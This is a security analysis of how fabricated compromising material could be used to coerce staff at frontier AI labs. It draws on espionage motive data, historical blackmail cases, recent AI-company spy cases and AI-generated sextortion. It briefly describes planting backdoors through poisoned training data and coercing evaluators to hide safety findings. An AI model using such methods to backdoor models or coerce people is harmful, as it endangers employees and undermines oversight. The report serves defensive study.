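# Insider coercion at frontier AI labs when compromising material can be fabricated

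## What would it mean to coerce someone at an AI lab?

Insider coercion means using threats to make someone misuse access that their employer has given them. At a frontier AI lab, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, that access can include the models, the methods behind them and the decisions about whether a model is safe to release. The best-known form of coercion is blackmail, in which someone threatens to publish compromising material unless the victim does what they demand. Blackmailers used to need a real secret, a staged scene or planted evidence. Generative AI, software that produces images, speech, video and text on request, now lets them make convincing evidence against a person who has done nothing wrong.

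Labs already treat their staff as targets for spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) cites the head of Strider, an intelligence company, who thinks big technology firms face the same kind of targeting as countries. *Silicon Valley* (The Korea Daily, 2026) describes counterintelligence training at OpenAI that covers honeypots, people who use romance or sex to get close to someone with access.

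Definitions of an insider differ on whether the person must have done anything yet. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary from the London defence think tank, reserves the term for someone who betrays trust or intends to. The US government definitions collected in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) are based on authorised access and cover harm that a person does "wittingly or unwittingly". The US approach is more useful for coercion, because labs should also consider an employee who has been threatened but has not yet responded. Here, an insider is anyone whose employer has given them access to something valuable and who could misuse it, willingly or under pressure. A coerced insider misuses it because of a threat.

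Compromising material is anything whose exposure would harm a person, such as photographs, messages, financial records or a recording. Writers on espionage often call it *kompromat*, the Russian word. The material may be true, staged, altered or invented. Fabricated material shows something that did not happen, whether it was forged by hand or made with an image generator. Mixed material combines true facts with invented ones, for example a real conference trip with a real colleague and a fake hotel-room recording. Sextortion is a threat to publish sexual images of someone unless they pay or meet some other demand.

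### What an insider could hand over

Most writing on lab security concentrates on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from the American policy research organisation RAND (2024), explains that a thief who copies the weights gets the benefit of all the computing power, data and research that went into training. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the copy, the thief needs only suitable hardware, at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and knowledge of the model's structure, which the thief might work out from the weights. These figures are for an older generation of models, but they show how much less it costs to run a stolen model than to train one.

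The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a thief also escapes the legal and commercial pressures that push companies to deploy their models safely. It found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one case, arguably two, in which a leading model leaked permanently.

Model weights can run to terabytes, so a lab has some chance of noticing someone copying them out. Algorithmic secrets are much smaller. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines them as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some of the most valuable can be explained in a short conversation, so a coerced researcher could give one away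 without leaving a record in any server log. A thief can also collect them without going near the servers. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 on suspicion of planting a recorder in a conference room, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*.

A coercer might prefer to have the insider change a model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which plants behaviour that serves the attacker, such as a backdoor triggered by a particular phrase. They think direct edits to the weights are fairly easy to spot, so an attacker is more likely to tamper with the training data. Most of the data that labs use in the later stages of training is private, so mainly insiders have access to it. A small amount of altered data can be enough. They cite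 work in which Anthropic researchers used 250 documents to plant backdoors in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

A coercer could also target safety decisions, the judgements that affect whether or how a model is trained, tested, released or restricted. Several labs have published policies that match required safeguards to a model's capabilities and risks, so a single test result or signature can delay a product or let it through. The coercer may want a favourable judgement, or may only want an employee to leave an alert unescalated or a bad result unreported. Such omissions are hard to detect because the employee takes no action.

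### Threats, bribes, lies and planted staff

An outsider could also get most of these things by payment, persuasion or a trick. In recruitment, the insider wants something that the outsider offers. RAND's examples include Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who said he spied for money, and Ana Montes, a US intelligence analyst whom Cuba recruited through her objections to American policy in Central America. Flattery can win over someone who feels undervalued, and an employee with a grievance may act without being recruited. A US court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, a case that *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites among the threats to AI companies. People like these have their own reasons to continue and to keep quiet, but someone acting under a threat usually wants it to stop, and may help the lab if coming forward looks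 safe enough.

A deceived employee does not have to agree to do anything wrong. RAND stresses that an adversary can pose as anybody and fit the story to the listener, for example by telling an employee who thinks AI is moving too fast about a scheme to slow it down. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add elicitation, which means steering a friendly technical chat towards details the other person did not mean to share. Placement avoids persuasion altogether, because the adversary sends its own person through the hiring process; *AI Security Priorities* points to North Korean operatives and deceptive remote hiring. Checks on new hires may catch a planted agent, but they do little to protect an honest engineer who receives a threat in her fourth year at the lab.

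The methods overlap in practice. A seducer may want pillow talk, or photographs for later blackmail. Expert opinion mostly doesn't separate them either. The twenty specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human intelligence, the espionage term for working through people, as the top threat to algorithmic secrets. RAND's 32 interviewees disagreed widely about how feasible such operations were against weights, though they generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. A lab can't learn from either result how much of the danger comes from threats and how much from bribes.

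### Who has access to what

Seniority is a poor guide to what a coerced employee could do. Banerjee and Aarne observe that executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Junior researchers and engineers work directly on the training pipelines, and their actions attract less notice. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a Chinese news story, relayed by Reuters, about an intern who allegedly sabotaged model training by tampering with code.

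A coercer could also benefit from threatening people the lab does not employ. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) counts contractors with privileged access as insiders. Weights are mostly kept in data centres, though a speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that labs sometimes still keep them on researchers' own hardware. In October 2023 OpenAI said it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with Microsoft, its technology partner, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Even this limited sharing gave a coercer reason to target people at a second company.

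Access varies between labs. The demands in the right-hand column are inferences from each role, not a record of attempts.

| Role | What the person can typically reach | What a coercer could demand |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and security engineers | Servers that hold weights, access controls, logs and alerts | A copy of the weights; credentials; silence about an alert |
| Training researchers | Training code and data, intermediate copies of models, unpublished methods | Algorithmic secrets; a hidden change to a model; sometimes weights |
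| Evaluators | Unreleased models, test designs, raw results | A favourable result; a missing finding; advance sight of the tests |
| Release approvers | Risk reports and the authority to sign off | Approval, delay or a looser restriction |
| Executives and board members | Strategy, budgets, power to grant exceptions | A favourable safety decision; an exception to a security rule; silence |
| Contractors | Whatever the job needs: data, tools, sometimes buildings | Credentials; altered training data; physical access |
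| Cloud-provider staff | The hardware and storage on which models run | Weights; credentials; silence about a breach |

These demands differ in how long the coercer has to keep control of the person. Handing over a credential takes minutes. A hidden change to a model may take weeks of normal-looking work among colleagues who know the employee well, and a release decision falls on a date the coercer does not choose. A fake that would be exposed within a week could still be enough to get the credential.

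### From the first threat to the second demand

A coercion attempt usually starts with choosing a target. According to RAND, human intelligence operations often begin with a search for people who have access and are vulnerable or open to influence, and the approach may come at a conference, through a professional contact or online. A blackmailer who can fabricate compromising material doesn't need to find someone with a real secret, so they can start with anyone who has the right access.

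The sender then threatens to use the material unless the employee meets a demand. The sender can lie about who they are and what they want, so the employee may not know whether they are helping a petty criminal or a foreign intelligence service. The first demand is often small, perhaps for a single file that looks harmless, and larger ones follow.

RAND describes a form of coercion that needs no compromising material at the start. The adversary persuades someone to commit a minor improper act, such as copying a file, by pretending it is trivial. The adversary then reveals that the act was very serious and threatens to turn the person in unless they continue. A stranger's offer of $1,000 for a small favour can be enough to start the process.

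The same mechanism works when the first threat relies on fabricated material. Suppose an engineer receives a fake recording of herself and a request for one internal document, and she sends the document to buy time. The blackmailer, who until then had nothing damaging that was true, now has messages proving that she gave confidential material to an outsider under threat and did not tell her employer. Even if an expert showed the next morning that the recording was synthetic, she would still have to explain why she sent the document.

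Her legal position may have changed as well. Banerjee and Aarne, writing about insiders who tamper with models, note that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Other cases would probably fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but to their knowledge no court has tested whether that law covers employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model. A frightened engineer is unlikely to work through these distinctions, but she knows she could lose her job and perhaps face prosecution, which is enough for a second threat to work.

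An employee's first act of compliance gives the blackmailer a real secret, even if the original material was fabricated. The hours or days before that act therefore matter a great deal to a lab, because the employee can still report the blackmailer without having anything to confess. Afterwards, she would have to report herself too. RAND's account of self-made leverage draws on expert interviews and published examples rather than a count of cases, so it is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it succeeds.

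### Who might make the threat

States can make the widest range of threats. RAND bases its security levels for labs, SL1 to SL5, on five categories of attacker. The top category has the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion for one operation, while the category below has 100 people, a year and $10 million. A state can jail people, and it can reach relatives who live on its territory. RAND cites accusations that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families. A fabricated photograph would add little to such threats against an employee whose parents live under that government, but it matters more against an employee the state has no other way to threaten. Exposure would harm a state's diplomatic relations and might provoke retaliation, which Banerjee and Aarne treat as a real constraint.

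Criminals can credibly threaten to publish sexual images. They can also credibly threaten violence, because even a petty criminal can find out where somebody lives. They mostly want money. Banerjee and Aarne leave them off their main list of actors who would tamper with a model because, they argue, tampering earns little compared with ransomware or stolen weights. A criminal who coerces a lab employee is therefore more likely to ask for cash, credentials or something to sell than for tampering.

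A competitor could make the best use of algorithmic secrets, because a stolen method is worth little without the computers, data and engineers to apply it. It could threaten to sue an employee or damage their career, or use an intermediary to threaten exposure. But a company could be ruined if it blackmails a rival's staff, and it can usually just offer the person a job instead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list former employees as a separate threat because they remember so much.

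Personal enemies, such as a former partner or an embittered colleague, have little money and probably no plan for a terabyte of model weights. But they know where the target was on a given weekend and which old messages are real, so they can combine real and fabricated material in a way that friends and managers would believe. They are more likely to demand something personal, such as a payment, a resignation, or silence about something they did themselves. They can also pass what they know to someone with larger aims.

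The employee may be unable to tell these senders apart. A state can pose as a gang, and a message that reads like ordinary sextortion may come from someone who wants a few hundred dollars or from someone who will later demand the lab's model weights.

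## How often has coercion turned insiders into spies?

Few of the spies whom American authorities have publicly identified acted because of a threat. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a Pentagon unit founded in 1986, has the longest record of their motives. *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992) covered the first 117 cases. The record grew to 150 cases in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) and to 173 in *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008).

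The latest report in the series, Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), covers 209 American citizens. Some were convicted in court. Others defected, died or made a deal before trial, and were included only if the evidence against them was clear. Coders worked from press accounts, biographies and other published sources. They recorded every motive they found for each person and chose a main one where there were several. The table gives the main motives, grouped by when the person began spying.

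| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Ingratiation (wanting to please someone) | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| *Coercion as a motive of any strength* | *7* | *2* | *2* |

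Coercion was the main motive for 5 of the 209 people, about 2 per cent, and played some part for 11, about 5 per cent. None of the 67 who began after 1979 spied mainly because of a threat, but the true rate could still be above zero. A common rule of thumb (three divided by the number of cases) puts the upper limit at about 4.5 per cent, assuming the 67 are a fair sample of all spies.

Herbig calls the ranking of motives "subjective and inexact", and for some spies the only evidence of motive is what they said afterwards. The count of coerced spies could therefore be too high or too low. A defendant who hopes for leniency has good reason to mention a threat, but one who is ashamed of compromising photographs may prefer the judge to think the motive was money.

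### Why the numbers fell

Herbig gives two explanations for the decline. Communist governments in Eastern Europe used to threaten people in the West through relatives who could not leave, and they lost this leverage once the borders opened after November 1989. Blackmailers had also threatened to reveal that someone was gay, a threat that weakened as American law and opinion changed.

Both explanations make sense for the years after 1990, but the drop came earlier. Coercion was not the main motive for anyone who began spying in the 1980s, and the Berlin Wall stood for almost all of that decade. A change in who was spying may explain part of the drop, since volunteers don't need to be blackmailed. The 1980s brought an influx of young servicemen, whom Herbig calls "wannabe spies", and more people in that group spied for money than in any other group.

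The overall percentage is also a poor guide to what happens when an intelligence service picks a target, because it includes volunteers. Of those who began spying in 1990 or later, 60 per cent volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited 60 per cent of the rest, or about 16 people, and family or friends recruited the others. If both of the partly coerced people in that group were among those 16, the partly coerced share of the services' recruits would be one in eight, compared with about one in thirty-three for the whole group.

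Intelligence services also have practical reasons to prefer a willing source. A source who hates the handler is harder to run for years and more likely to confess. Herbig quotes a CIA study in which good handling is meant to "stabilize and reassure the spy" so that the person can keep spying as long as possible. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow on and off for 15 years, wrote to his handlers in 2000 that he hated their silence and asked them at least to say goodbye.

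Handlers do not always use a threat that is available to them. Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman working for a Chinese contact, befriended Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst. Kuo paid for trips to Las Vegas, covered his gambling and held out the prospect of a partnership in a consulting firm. He also let Bergersen think the information was going to Taiwan. In a rental car bugged by the FBI, Bergersen worried aloud that he would go to jail if anyone found out he had shared a classified report. Kuo could have exploited that fear, which is the kind of self-made leverage RAND describes. Instead, in the recording, he calms Bergersen down and says he will only take notes.

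This preference for willing sources may not fully apply to AI labs, because a coercer who wants only a credential needs to control the person for minutes rather than years.

### Newer American and British figures

PERSEREC has since built a second dataset with a narrower entry rule. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) covers 83 people who took US Defense Department material, were arrested after November 1985, and had been convicted or pleaded guilty by the end of 2017. Two researchers coded each case separately, and a third settled the disagreements they could not resolve.

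They found at least one motive for 79 of the 83 people. Money was a motive for 40 and ideology for 25. Blackmail, which they defined as a "real or perceived threat of coercion", was a motive for 5, or about 6 per cent. They separately counted two honeytraps, cases where the insider wanted to please a lover who was, or seemed to be, working for the other side.

The 6 per cent is about twice the rate in Herbig's report, where 4 of the 141 people who began spying after 1979 felt some coercion. But only a handful of people account for the difference. The definitions also differ, and some of those arrested after 1985 may have started spying before 1980.

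Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), then the government's adviser on protective security, published its *Insider Data Collection Study* in 2013. The study drew on more than 120 cases from public bodies and private companies. It covered sabotage and the corruption of internal processes as well as leaks, so it is more relevant to AI labs than a list of Cold War spies. The main motive was financial gain in 47 per cent of cases, ideology in 20 per cent, a desire for recognition in 14 per cent, loyalty to friends, family or country in 14 per cent, and revenge in 6 per cent. Allowing for rounding, these figures account for the whole sample, which leaves no separate share for coercion.

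### The people missing from the data

Espionage data can show how many known spies had been threatened, but not how employees respond to threats, which is what a lab would like to know. If blackmailers approach a hundred people and investigators catch two who complied, the database will list two coerced spies, whether the other 98 refused or complied without being caught.

Even as an estimate of the share of spies who are coerced, Herbig's 5 per cent depends on who gets caught. She has no doubt that some spies have escaped detection and that other cases never became public. If coerced spies are half as likely as other spies to appear in the records, the true share would be about 10 per cent. If they are a tenth as likely, it would be over a third, and if they are twice as likely, it would be below 3 per cent.

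It is hard to say which of these is closest. American investigators catch many spies through stings, and 28 of the 83 people whom Jaros and colleagues studied had dealt with an undercover agent or informant. A sting works well on someone looking for a buyer, but a coerced insider already has one. Bank deposits or a car that the salary does not explain can also expose someone who spies for money. On the other hand, 21 of the 83 had told someone outside the plot, usually a friend or colleague, what they were doing, and a frightened person might need to talk more than a greedy one. Guilt could also bring coerced spies forward. If so, they might reach a quiet deal with the authorities, and the study would miss them because it included only people who were convicted or pleaded guilty.

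Refusals leave even less trace. For *Economic Espionage*, a behavioural study, the American research organisation MITRE sent employees three messages modelled on real approaches by foreign adversaries, each more openly a recruitment attempt than the last. Employees reported at most 39 per cent of such incidents. The messages contained nothing embarrassing about the recipient. Someone who ignores a message with a sexual photograph attached has more to lose by reporting it, so the reporting rate for blackmail could well be lower, though the experiment did not test that.

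The PERSEREC samples are also a small part of known espionage. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, identified 1,485 people who spied on US soil for governments or companies between 1990 and 2019, 890 of them born abroad. Herbig counts 67 people for roughly the same period because she includes only American citizens, and mostly cases involving government secrets. Her figures would not include a foreign engineer who takes a company's trade secrets, the sort of insider an AI lab might worry about.

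Few of the espionage cases that American investigators have detected began with threats. The percentages don't measure how often people give in when threatened, and individual cases are more useful for that question.

### Four people who were threatened

John Vassall was a clerk in the naval attaché's office at the British embassy in Moscow. In the mid-1950s Soviet intelligence officers got him drunk at a party and photographed him having sex with men, which was a crime in both countries. They later showed him the pictures and threatened him with exposure and prosecution, and he began handing over documents. After moving back to London, he kept passing on documents from the Admiralty, the government department that ran the Royal Navy, until his arrest in 1962. A court sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

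By then the threat was no longer his only reason to keep spying. The Soviets had paid him steadily, and he had rented a flat in an expensive London block that he could not afford on a clerk's salary. Lord Radcliffe's official tribunal on the affair reported on this in 1963. A researcher classifying the case would have to choose between coercion and money as Vassall's main motive, and the answer might be different for 1955 and 1962. This is one reason to take the 11 people who felt some coercion as seriously as the 5 for whom it was the main motive.

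Irvin Scarbeck, a married American diplomat in Warsaw, had an affair with a young Polish woman. In late 1960 Polish agents burst into her flat and photographed the two together. They threatened to expose him and to punish her. Scarbeck gave them classified documents and used his new contacts to help her get out of Poland. A jury convicted him in 1961, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict the following year. The photographs gave the agents their initial leverage, but much of the pressure came from the threat to punish a woman he loved.

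Joseph Alsop, one of Washington's best-known newspaper columnists, fell into almost the same trap as Vassall. While he was visiting Moscow in early 1957, Soviet agents photographed him in a hotel room with a man and then asked for his cooperation. According to *Taking on the World*, Robert Merry's 1996 biography of Alsop and his brother, Alsop went to the American ambassador, his old friend Charles Bohlen, who got him out of the country quickly. Alsop then wrote a full account for the CIA, including his sexual history.

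Telling the truth hurt Alsop, because J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI director, passed the story to senior members of the Eisenhower administration, some of whom disliked Alsop's columns. In 1970 someone mailed copies of the photographs to people in Washington. But the government had known for thirteen years by then, and Alsop went on writing his column.

In the fourth case, a communications officer who handled coded messages at the Japanese consulate in Shanghai killed himself in May 2004. The *Yomiuri Shimbun*, a Japanese newspaper, later published a note in which he said Chinese agents had used his relationship with a woman to press him for information about the consulate and its staff. He wrote that he could not betray his country. Japan protested to Beijing, but China denied the account and attributed his death to work pressure. The account of coercion therefore relies on the note and the Japanese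 government's findings.

The quality of the material does not explain why these people acted so differently. Vassall and Alsop are the closest comparison, because the same service used the same method on both men in the same city within a few years, and both sets of photographs were real. But the two men faced different consequences if they told someone. Alsop could go to Bohlen, a powerful friend who had no authority to sack him, and his readers and editors, not a government, decided whether he kept his job. Vassall was a junior clerk with no such friend, and telling his superiors would have meant confessing to a crime and almost certainly ending his career.

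Reporting the threat might have saved Scarbeck's own position, but it would not have helped the woman in Warsaw. The officer in Shanghai refused to cooperate, and as far as the published accounts show, he told his colleagues about the threat only in the notes he left when he killed himself. A lab that judged its safety by whether secrets got out would count his case as a success despite his death.

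Four cases are too few to prove that people refuse because they have someone safe to tell. Alsop was also rich, famous and unusually stubborn, and he was only passing through Moscow, whereas Vassall had to go on living there. Still, an employer can change whom its staff can safely tell, and having someone safe to tell made a visible difference in the two most similar cases.

### Threats against relatives

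A government that can reach an employee's parents can coerce the employee without compromising photographs. It can threaten the parents with arrest or the loss of a job, or just let the employee know that officials have visited them. This can work even if the employee has nothing to hide, and there is no evidence for an expert to examine.

Herbig lists threats to relatives in Eastern Europe as one of the two main forms of coercion in the early Cold War. She says these threats stopped because the governments that made them collapsed, an explanation that applies only to that region. Many engineers at American technology companies have family in countries whose governments can still stop people from leaving.

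Many more known spies had family abroad than were coerced. In Herbig's most recent group, 31 of 67 people had foreign relatives, and only 2 had felt any coercion. Jaros and colleagues found that 44 of their 83 had a foreign relative, friend or business contact who might have exposed them to pressure or inducement, and they counted 5 cases of blackmail. Neither report compares spies with colleagues who had the same ties and never spied, so the figures are no reason to treat a foreign family as a warning sign.

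Some coercion of this kind may be recorded in the data as divided loyalties. Herbig lists divided loyalties as the main motive for 24 of the 67 people who began spying in 1990 or later, up from 13 of 74 in the 1980s. Most of those people probably did want to help another country, and many said so in court. But suppose an official speaks to an engineer's father in person, and the father passes on the message when the engineer visits home. Investigators in the United States would find the stolen files and the contacts with a foreign government, but they might never learn about the conversation. The engineer would have a strong reason not to mention it, because the father still lives in that country.

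### Cases at AI companies

The recent espionage cases at AI companies look more like Kuo's than Vassall's. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco found Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Ding had uploaded more than two thousand pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to a personal account. While still employed at Google, he had discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up, and he founded another. He applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai authorities. Prosecutors said he was building a business with stolen technology, and they did not allege that anyone had threatened him.

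The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on 9 October 2026, and his case has not reached a verdict. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder on 30 September behind a television in a conference room where executives discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government. The company concluded that the recorder had been there for about two days. Security cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to use it.

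Prosecutors have charged him only with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with economic espionage or acting as a foreign agent.

Prosecutors described Alfozan's foreign contacts in a court filing in support of keeping him in custody, which The Hacker News' *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Detained in Spy Device Case as Saudi Royal Contacts Emerge* (2026) quotes at length. They allege that he exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026, the last of them four days before his arrest. According to the filing, this person wanted him to join an AI venture in Saudi Arabia and wrote in May 2026 that the country needed him more than the United States did. Alfozan allegedly signalled agreement and said that he would not leave OpenAI until his shares had vested.

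In that account, the royal was trying to hire him and did not threaten him or his family. Prosecutors have not said what he meant to do with the recordings (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*). The messages could be a sign that he was collecting secrets for a future employer, or they could be unrelated to the recorder.

The two sides also disagree about why Alfozan booked his family one-way flights to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. Prosecutors argue that he planned to flee, and add that a Saudi military official arranged for his wife and baby son to leave after the arrest. His lawyers say he bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, for a paternity leave of about two months. They describe the official as his wife's brother-in-law, and told the court that Alfozan was weeks away from a US citizenship interview. The judge refused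 to release him, and doubted whether a bond would keep him from fleeing if the Saudi government could repay the money.

Observers disagree on how professional the operation was. OpenAI called the device sophisticated and said it had been designed to evade detection. Uren (2026), in *OpenAI's Kazoo-Grade Spying Incident*, thought the attempt "almost comically amateur", noting that the device was built on a $13.90 hobbyist circuit board and that whoever hid it had wrapped it in toilet paper. If he is right, a foreign service is somewhat less likely to have planned it, though one could have encouraged an amateur and left him to work out the details.

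Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites the *Wall Street Journal*. He remained in custody, and his next hearing was set for 17 November.

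## How has fabricated compromising material been used so far?

None of the recent cases at AI companies involved fabricated evidence, and no one is publicly known to have used AI-fabricated material to get secrets out of an insider. Blackmailers have sent fake sexual images to government ministers, local councillors and hospital staff, but they asked for money. The closest espionage case happened in 2009, before generative AI. A diplomat in Moscow refused a blackmail approach, and a partly fake video of him then appeared online.

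The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because coerced insiders can go uncounted, as they can in the espionage records. But if the method were common, some of the people who refused would probably have spoken up by now, as officials in Singapore and South Korea did when they received demands for money.

### Fakes before generative AI

In August 2009 a Russian news site posted a video that seemed to show Brendan Kyle Hatcher, a married American diplomat, with prostitutes. Hatcher was the American embassy's contact for religious and human rights groups. American officials said the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, had made the video to recruit or discredit him, and that it appeared after he rejected a blackmail approach, according to ABC News' *U.S. Protests Russian 'Sex Tape' Used to Smear American Diplomat* (2009).

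Much of the footage was real, which made the invented sex scene easier to believe. A State Department official told ABC that the man walking through Moscow at the start was Hatcher, filmed about five years earlier when he was a tourist and did not yet work for the government. A camera hidden in the ceiling of a hotel room had also filmed him in his underwear. The video then cuts to the same room with the lights off, where a man and a woman seem to have sex. It is too dark to identify either of them, and Hatcher denied that he was the man.

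Staff at the State Department, Hatcher's employer, watched the video and decided it was fake. According to an official, they did not bother with a forensic examination. The ambassador, John Beyrle, protested to the Russian Foreign Ministry. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Says Diplomat Caught in Sex Smear* reports that he also said in a television interview that he had full confidence in Hatcher, who would stay in his job. The public evidence that the video was fake is therefore mostly the word of Hatcher and the State Department.

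A few weeks earlier, a video appeared online that allegedly showed a British diplomat, James Hudson, with two prostitutes. He resigned within days and never publicly denied that the video was genuine.

Beyrle thought the people behind the Hatcher video wanted to "smear him in the eyes of his contacts". David Majors, a former FBI counterintelligence agent, told ABC that a fake tape would not have worked to recruit Hatcher, though it could have made his job in Russia harder. By then, Hatcher's employer had already cleared him. Someone who expects their employer to believe the video is in a weaker position to refuse a recruiter's demands.

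Fabricated evidence can also do great harm without a blackmail demand. Yoann Barbereau ran the Irkutsk branch of the Alliance Française, a French cultural organisation, until Russian police arrested him in February 2015. *Frenchman Tells Of Daring Escape From Siberia* (Synovitz, 2017) gives his account. He says hackers broke into his computer through his Wi-Fi and stole private photographs, including some of him and his five-year-old daughter naked after a shower. Someone then combined these with images of child abuse in a video and posted it on a local parenting website. A moderator took it down within minutes, but a young mother had already copied it onto a disc, which she gave to the FSB ten days later.

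A Russian court convicted Barbereau of child pornography offences and sentenced him to 15 years in a labour camp. Russia's Foreign Ministry stands by the verdict. His former wife says the family photographs were innocent, and that investigators made her sign a false statement by threatening to jail her and put their daughter in an orphanage. An independent examination of the disc might have settled the dispute, but the police say they have lost the disc. Barbereau's claim that somebody framed him is plausible but unproven.

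He doesn't know who would have ordered it. His best guess is that he was targeted because he was too close to the mayor of Irkutsk, who had won office as an opponent of President Putin's party. He also thinks local officers saw a chance to advance their careers, just after France halted delivery of two warships to Russia. If he is right, the fabricators wanted to remove or punish him and were not seeking his cooperation.

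The French government, which helped fund his branch, supported him but could not solve the problem. Shortly before the verdict, Barbereau cut off his electronic tag and went to the French embassy in Moscow, which sheltered him for 14 months while diplomats negotiated. He eventually walked across the border into Estonia. Estonian authorities fined him 300 euros and released him after two days, according to Postimees' *A Frenchman escaped from the clutches of the FSB through Estonia*. Russia still wanted him on the original charges when RFE/RL's *Frenchman Writes Book On Prison Time, Escape From Russia* reported on his 2020 memoir.

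The main difference between the two men was who had to be convinced. Hatcher's career depended on the State Department, which believed him, whereas French support couldn't clear Barbereau's name in the Russian court that would decide whether he went free. An AI lab's support would be similarly limited if a blackmailer threatened to send fabricated evidence to an employee's spouse, or to the police in the country where the employee's parents live.

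### One public photograph is enough

Before generative AI, a criminal who wanted to blackmail a stranger with sexual images usually had to get the images first. *Traces of Abuse* (Wyss, Turk et al., 2026) describes a typical case. The offender meets the victim on a dating site and moves the conversation to a messaging app, where the two exchange explicit pictures. The offender then threatens to publish the victim's pictures unless the victim pays. With an image generator, the offender can make explicit pictures from an ordinary photograph on the victim's social media and send a threat without any earlier contact.

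Criminals could blackmail people without a real image even before generative AI. A skilled photo editor could make a fake, and from 2018 criminals sent huge numbers of emails claiming to have filmed the recipient through a webcam. Often the only "proof" they offered was an old password from a data leak. With generative AI, they can make a fake picture without editing skills and include it in the email.

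Tools for making fake nudes are easy to find. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) examined about 282,000 comments from 4chan and 78,000 posts and comments from Reddit, all from June to November 2025. The Reddit material included links to 54 commercial apps that turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. On 4chan, experienced users shared free models and taught beginners to use them. The paper linked these teachers to 56 per cent of the cases in which a newcomer began making images. With such help, a personal enemy with no technical background could now produce material that once took practice to make.

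Wyss and colleagues studied how generative AI could affect police investigations by comparing the evidence offenders leave when they use it with the evidence they leave when they don't, across four kinds of image-based sexual abuse. They used invented scenarios based on earlier research and reported cases, so the paper explains how investigations could become harder but doesn't measure how often they fail.

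In one sextortion scenario, the offender used to spend time talking to the victim on at least two platforms. The offender could make a mistake in any conversation, and each platform held registration details that investigators could compare. An offender who starts with a fake image has much less contact with the victim, so investigators have less to examine. The image generator may keep records of uploads and payments, but police usually can't ask for them until they have a suspect. If they find one and search the suspect's devices, they may find new evidence, such as the software or the original photographs.

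Another of their scenarios matters for threats from people the victim knows. The victim of a genuine leaked private video can often work out who made it, because only one other person was in the room, and the video may also show that person's tattoos or a shared flat. A synthetic video gives no such clue, because almost anyone could have made it from public photographs.

According to the paper, generative AI does not seem to have changed the stage at which the offender asks for payment. The paper is about money, but the point probably applies to secrets too. A blackmailer who wants files still has to tell the insider what to take and where to send it, and that contact can leave evidence.

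Criminals can also make a fake more convincing with true details. *Компромат в три хода* (Булгаков, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*, reports that blackmailers are combining AI-made images with their victims' personal data from databases. This is a news report from one country and does not measure how common the practice is. The Hatcher video shows why blackmailers would do this, and they can now get from a database the kind of true detail that once took a hidden camera.

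### How common is it?

Most published figures on sextortion don't distinguish real images from fabricated ones. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received more than 54,000 sextortion reports in 2024, up from about 34,000 the year before. The FBI had warned in June 2023 that criminals were turning ordinary social media photographs into fake sexual images and using them for blackmail. The center's totals don't show how many complaints involved fake images, so generative AI may have caused much of the increase or very little of it.

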